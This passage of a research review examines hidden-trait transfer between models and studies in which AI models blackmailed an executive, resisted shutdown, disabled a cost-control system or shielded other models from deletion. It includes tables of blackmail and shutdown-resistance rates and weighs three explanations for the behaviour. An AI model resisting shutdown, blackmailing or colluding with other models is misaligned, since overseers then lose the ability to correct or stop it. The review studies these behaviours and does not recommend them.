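The numbers contain a signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. Students trained on these sequences still acquired 40–92% of the original preference in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers between answers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so the signal there must lie mainly in how the numbers follow one another or relate to the prompt.

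By counting how often each number appears, an auditor might therefore find that some are unusually common, but not that the teacher loved wolves. Schrodi and colleagues, whose work *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* summarises, traced most of the transfer to the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. To find these positions, an auditor would need the teacher or some candidate traits to compare. The same summary mentions a method that recovers the teacher's trait from the data by optimising a prompt, so an auditor who suspects a hidden signal could still find it.

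Records of where the data came from would be a simpler clue. If they show that another model wrote the examples, an auditor can test that model for the same trait. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data after the goblin investigation, but any remaining examples written by a related model with the habit could in principle still pass on a little of it.

The student's answer about its favourite animal is a by-product in the strict sense. Fine-tuning rewards the student only for predicting numbers, and no training example contains a question about animals. Nief and colleagues suggest that an internal signal for the teacher's preference helps the student reproduce the teacher's numbers. If so, training selected for the signal because it lowered the loss, and the signal then carried over to the student's answers about animals.

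### Finding the trait and finding its cause

One of Minder and colleagues' 33 models was a student model that had learned to love cats by training on numbers. The activation comparison revealed this without any conversation with the model, even though a reader of the training data would have seen only numbers. In one case the investigator concluded that the model had been "finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content." This was wrong about the cause, since the training data contained no cats or pets, but the investigator still received the top grade of 5 because it was graded only on whether it had identified what the model loved.

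Even a student's trait can mislead investigators about which teacher it learned from. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how a teacher's preference affected a range of possible answers by the student, and found that a related trait sometimes rose more than the teacher's own. For instance, a student that favours one shade of green might have learned from a teacher that favoured another. It is also unclear what passes from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that studies of preferences use teachers that like something, so they cannot distinguish a liking for owls from a general tendency to mention them. Testing students of a teacher that dislikes owls would help distinguish the two.

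Planted traits probably make audits look easier than they are. Researchers usually plant a trait in a short final stage of training with one theme. OpenAI's reward for playful writing, by contrast, was one influence among many in a long training process, which is closer to the broad training that left no readable trace. Anthropic's CHIVE pipeline looks for unexpected behaviours nobody planted and explains them by editing the prompt and observing what changes. Investigators with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these edits no better than investigators who only read the transcript. This does not contradict Minder and colleagues' success, because the task was to predict a model's responses, not to find the training that had produced them.

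Auditing games could directly test whether investigators can identify what caused a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues have released models with 14 planted behaviours, each in one version trained on documents and another trained on demonstrations. Investigators could be given both versions of the flattering model, for example, and asked which was trained on which kind of data. Someone who knew only that both models flatter users would guess correctly half the time.

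## Blackmail and resistance to shutdown in models whose training is not public

In simulated tests, models from several companies blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them, or disabled a script that was about to shut them down. These behaviours attracted the most attention in 2025, and nobody had deliberately trained the models to show them. The companies publish little about their training data and rewards, but researchers have tested three explanations: training rewarded models for getting past obstacles, models learned the behaviour from text about hostile AI, or the tests themselves produced it.

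### The blackmail test

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the messages reveal that a supervisor plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and that the same supervisor is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose the affair. Fortune (2025) reported the rates for five models, and Particle.news' *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* adds four more:

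| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted scenario) | 12% |
| o3 (adapted scenario) | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted scenario) | 1% |

The last three rates come from modified versions of the test, so they are not directly comparable with the others. The Decoder reports that the original scenarios were tailored to Anthropic's models.

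Most models still used blackmail when the researchers gave them no goal and said that the replacement would have the same aims. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that in a deliberately extreme variant, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

### The shutdown test

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, used a much simpler set-up, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). They asked 13 models to solve maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that fetching the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

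With no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

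Most models also resisted more when the researchers moved the instruction to the system prompt, according to *The Law of Stop*. This was unexpected because the system prompt takes priority over anything the user writes. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that Grok 4 resisted 97% of the time with the instruction in the system prompt.

Thorstad notes that when models were explicitly told to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13 models, and suggests that the other models' results might count against widespread resistance. The shutdown and blackmail tests also seem to measure different things. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3 resisted in roughly nine out of ten runs, yet it was among the models least likely to blackmail. It was given an adapted blackmail scenario, but a single drive to survive would not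 easily explain such a large difference.

### Where newer models stand

Anthropic reports a rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on its agentic misalignment tests. Broader tests in 2026 found resistance to shutdown in most of the models tested, but at far lower rates than in 2025.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents at work. Agents often read files and web pages that may contain malicious instructions, so an agent may ignore a request to stop only because its source is uncertain. The researchers therefore gave the models a tool for checking whether a request carried the trusted operator's signature. They also ran a smaller comparison without the signature or the tool. In a third test, they hid a fake stop request in the data, and the correct response was to carry on. The middle four columns of the table show how often each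 model failed to stop. SWE-bench Verified contains software repairs, and Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench, signature check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, signature check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
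| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's model Fable 5 ignored 23% of unsigned shutdown requests and none of the signed ones. It also complied with only one fake request. The model may mostly be cautious about unsigned text, although the 23% figure alone could suggest that it resists shutdown.

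In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cost-control system is about to end a training run, and the agent can either request an extension or disable the control. The models took the kind of shortcut the researchers were looking for in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

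A related behaviour, protecting other models from deletion, appeared much more often in a study by researchers at two Californian universities. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, tasks that would cause another model to be deleted, such as clearing files from a server. According to tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni*, all seven often protected the other model instead, although they weren't instructed to.

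Low scores on the 2025 blackmail test require some care to interpret, because newer models' training may have covered the test or similar scenarios. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling it, and other developers' training data may have included online material about it.

### The case for each explanation

Reinforcement learning on coding and similar work rewards finished tasks. An agent that works around a crashed server or a locked file finishes more often than one that gives up, so persistence correlates with reward. A shutdown script is another obstacle to finishing, and a model could work around it without having met one in training, because the habit could transfer, as dishonesty apparently did from cheating on tests. The results of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues fit this explanation well. Blocking the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut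 could complete the task, raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, whereas telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites an older finding by Perez and colleagues that models with more RLHF training expressed more reluctance to be shut down. But those models were answering questionnaires, and RLHF rewards what raters like, which is not the same as rewarding task completion.

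A theoretical argument makes this explanation more general. Philosophers call self-preservation *instrumentally convergent*, meaning that it helps with almost any goal. Suppose an agent values the outcome at $U$ if it keeps running and at $P$ if somebody shuts it down. Left alone, shutdown has probability $g$. Tampering lowers this to $f$, and the agent's expected gain from tampering is

$$(g - f)(U - P)$$

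which is positive whenever the agent does better by running. Thornley, whose work Thorstad discusses, proves a more general version that does not need numerical values. On this argument, training never has to reward resistance. It only has to produce a model that pursues goals, and resistance follows as a by-product. Thorstad objects that agents may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that usefulness for one of them doesn't make self-preservation worthwhile overall.

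The pretraining explanation is that models learned this behavior from text such as science fiction, which is full of computers that refuse to be switched off. To a base model, an email archive with an AI facing shutdown, a secret affair and a deadline resembles the opening of a thriller, in which blackmail is a likely next scene. This explains why models blackmailed even without a task to finish, which is harder to explain with the first account. It might also explain why models protect each other without being given that goal, although tportal reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly to delete the other model and said that doing so would be unethical or harmful.

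On the third account, there may be no stable trait to explain, because the tests, like Barash's stuffed bluebird, may create the behaviour they appear to reveal. The maths test told models both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, two conflicting instructions, without always specifying which took priority. The blackmail test gave models a small inbox that contained both a threat and a means of removing it.

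The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Base models | Clearer instructions | Changed training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing tasks | Little resistance until reinforcement learning | Help if the model values obedience more than finishing | New rewards change the rate, but new stories about AI do not |
| Text about hostile AI | Resistance is already present | Help only partly, since the story still invites it | Less hostile or more benign text lowers the rate |
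| Unclear or contrived tests | Behaviour depends on the wording at every stage | Remove most of it | Has little effect unless it changes how models read instructions |

### What clearer instructions can show

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rebuilt the maths test in 2025 to examine the third explanation. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs with no advance instruction and in 84% when the user had told it to allow shutdown. Its written reasoning in the other runs suggested that it failed to comply because it was looking for a way to complete the problems or save its answers. That reasoning often included the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle.

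The team then told the model that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that it should comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. The model complied in all 1,000 runs, and compliance stayed at 100% when the message said that a newer model would wipe and replace it. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each. In a control experiment, the shutdown request arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, so it no longer conflicted with the task. All three models complied every time and showed no sign of trying to keep running for its own sake.

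This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in that environment. It is much weaker evidence against the goal-based explanation, which also predicts that a model with no task left will stop. Suppose a model attaches a cost $c$ to disobeying an instruction. It will tamper only if

$$(g - f)(U - P) > c$$

If a model values finishing its task at 1 and stopping early at 0, and tampering cuts the chance of shutdown from 100% to 10%, then it gains 0.9 by tampering. It will therefore tamper if disobeying an unclear instruction carries a penalty of 0.5, but not if disobeying a clear one carries a penalty of 2, even though its motive is the same in both cases. Palisade's researchers have attributed the resistance largely to a tendency to complete tasks rather than to survive, so they and the DeepMind team disagree less than the headlines suggested.

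Researchers still disagree about what to infer for other situations. If models take their goals from the prompt, developers can include a rule that shutdown comes first. If long reinforcement learning gives models goals of their own, those goals may eventually override such a rule. Testing stronger goals while keeping the rule the same would help, because a single result of 0% isn't enough to determine $c$.

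Ambiguous instructions alone don't easily explain some of the results. Most models resisted more when the same rule was in the system prompt, where it should be at least as clear. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* reports that Palisade's models also resisted more when told they would "never run again" after shutdown. The DeepMind team saw no effect from a similar threat, but they combined it with an unambiguous instruction. In Anthropic's study, direct instructions against harmful acts did not reliably prevent blackmail.

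The signature check in *ShutdownMod* removes a different ambiguity, about who is asking. Most models complied far more often with the check, though the runs with and without it also differed in how many points in each task the researchers tested. Compliance also depended on how the request was worded. On Terminal-Bench without the check, models ignored 31.1% of warnings that they had nearly used up their token budget and should stop, but only 3.1% of requests from a human overseer. Some models read the budget warning as a deadline, including Kimi K3, which wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

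Models occasionally fail to stop even after confirming that the request is genuine. Biyani and colleagues also replayed real developers' conversations, and models failed to stop in 1.4% of cases. In 60.8% of those failures, or about 0.9% of all responses, the model had already confirmed the request. Some models' stated reason was to finish or submit their work. The scoring somewhat overstates the problem, because in 18.5% of the failures whose reasons the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

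If unfinished work drives resistance, models might resist more as a task progresses. DeepSeek V4 Pro's resistance rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% early in the conversation to 6.1% near the end. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it stopped calling the requests suspicious. A measured rate can therefore reflect both a habit of finishing work and doubts about who sent the request.

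The effect of a scenario's contrivance is harder to test. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gave specially trained versions of open Qwen models the blackmail scenario and added a statement that the situation was real. The statement made no clear difference, but the models had shown little sign of suspecting a test without it. Adding a goal to the system prompt that put results above ethics raised blackmail from 11 of 60 runs to 23 of 60. Three other goals did not raise it, which counts against the idea that any goal will produce blackmail.

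### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text from which a filter had removed most material about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

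The researchers then asked what an AI assistant would do in several thousand scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful but useful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The table gives the share of harmful choices before any post-training:

| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
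|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

This experiment changed the training itself, and it shows that text about AI can change how a model predicts an AI will act. The evidence that hostile text is responsible is weaker. Extra stories about harmful AI raised the rate of harmful answers by six percentage points on the first set of questions and not at all on the second. Filtering helped more, but it removed neutral and favourable accounts of AI as well as hostile ones. With two options per question, guessing gives 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may not reflect much preference for harm. The error bars come from varying the wording of the questions, not from repeating the training.

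Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference training. When a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on the well-behaved examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model pretrained on more text about harmful AI now also did better than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to such text may make bad behaviour easier to train away. If so, the amount of text about harmful AI in pretraining is a poor guide to how a finished assistant behaves.

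Choosing an answer in a quiz also differs from sending a threatening email. None of these models went through reinforcement learning on long tasks, so the experiment cannot show how much such training might add.

### Anthropic's own explanation

Anthropic has records that could in principle settle the question for its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three origins for the blackmail in Claude 4: rewards in safety training that mistakenly encouraged it, side effects of other training such as work on capabilities, or gaps in safety training that left the model to fall back on its pretraining. They conclude that the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tools, while in the blackmail test the model acts through email.

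Several experiments support this. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI was not named Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude. The researchers also trained a base model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat examples. This model misbehaved less than a copy given only the chat examples, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on positive stories and a larger collection of documents describing Anthropic's principles for Claude reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

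Teaching the model the reasons for good conduct worked better than training it to imitate good conduct. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted a similar temptation lowered average misbehaviour across three scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts with fuller ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. Conversations in which the model advised a *user* facing the dilemma worked equally well with far less data. Training evidently had to change a broader habit than the model's response to one kind of email.

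These experiments show what reduces the behaviour more clearly than where it came from. Positive stories reduced it, but so did advice on ethical dilemmas and chat training with unused tools in the prompt, and any of these could work without reversing the original cause. To test whether stories about hostile AI were the source, Anthropic would have to remove them from the pretraining data and train again, roughly as Tice and colleagues did on a smaller scale.

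The evidence against the reward explanation has a larger gap. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model and found that misalignment fell, even in the version with no special preparation. But they used only environments designed to teach harmlessness, which they expected to be the most likely to reduce misalignment. Their result makes it unlikely that such environments caused the blackmail, but it provides little evidence about rewards for completing programming tasks, which are the most likely source of a habit of removing obstacles. Training the same checkpoint on capability tasks alone would provide more direct evidence about those rewards.

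Anthropic's public summary went further than its technical post. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as believing that the "original source" of the behavior was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The post supports a narrower claim, that the model reverted to expectations from pretraining in situations its safety training had not covered. It says those expectations probably came from science fiction, but Anthropic had not tested this by removing science fiction from the pretraining data.

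A company that can compare its own training runs can investigate what caused a model's behavior far better than an outsider who can only send prompts. But it also has an interest in the answer, because blaming old stories on the internet is more comfortable than blaming a reward that its staff designed, although Anthropic also blames its own safety training. Outsiders cannot inspect the data mixture, rerun the comparison or look for an experiment that came out differently. Tice and colleagues have released their models and data, so their partial support for the pretraining explanation is easier to check, but it concerns other models and a different kind of test.

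### Why sixteen models are not sixteen independent cases

Many companies' models behaved alike in 2025, which is partly why the results seemed convincing, but this similarity does little to separate the three explanations because all three predict it. The companies train on much of the same web text, they all reward finished tasks, and Lynch and colleagues gave their models closely similar scenarios.

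Biologists face a similar problem when they compare species. If 16 related birds share a beak shape and a diet, those traits may have evolved together only once, in a common ancestor. Biologists therefore use a family tree to count evolutionary changes rather than species. Models are also related, because developers build several from one base model, copy one another's published methods and sometimes fine-tune on another model's answers, which can pass on traits that no reader would notice in the data.

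A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly this reduces the evidence. If every pair among $n$ cases has the same correlation $\rho$, an average over them is only as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. For 16 models, a correlation of 0.2 leaves the equivalent of 4, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves fewer than 2. The true correlation for blackmail is unknown and surely differs between pairs, but even a modest value matters. Running each model thousands of times does not help, since this measures each model's rate more precisely without adding unrelated models.

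*Instrumental Choices* hints at such clustering. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 shortcuts (66.3%). Their combined rate was 17%, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Google's training could have produced the same tendency in both, in which case they should count as little more than one independent case.

To correct for ancestry, researchers would need to know which models share pretraining data, base models or synthetic examples, and companies rarely disclose this. Researchers can make a rough estimate by comparing the models' outputs. If two models often choose the same wrong answer to questions with many wrong options, they are more likely to share a source, although a misleading question can also lead unrelated models to the same mistake.

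Comparing models within one family avoids much of the problem, because they differ in fewer ways. The open Qwen models blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs without a goal, which suggests that such work does not require a company's largest system. Researchers could give the shutdown and blackmail tests to an open model such as OLMo 3 at each stage of training, then repeat its reinforcement learning with random rewards. Resistance that appeared only when the model was rewarded for finishing tasks would support the first explanation, while resistance already present in the base model would point to the pretraining text.
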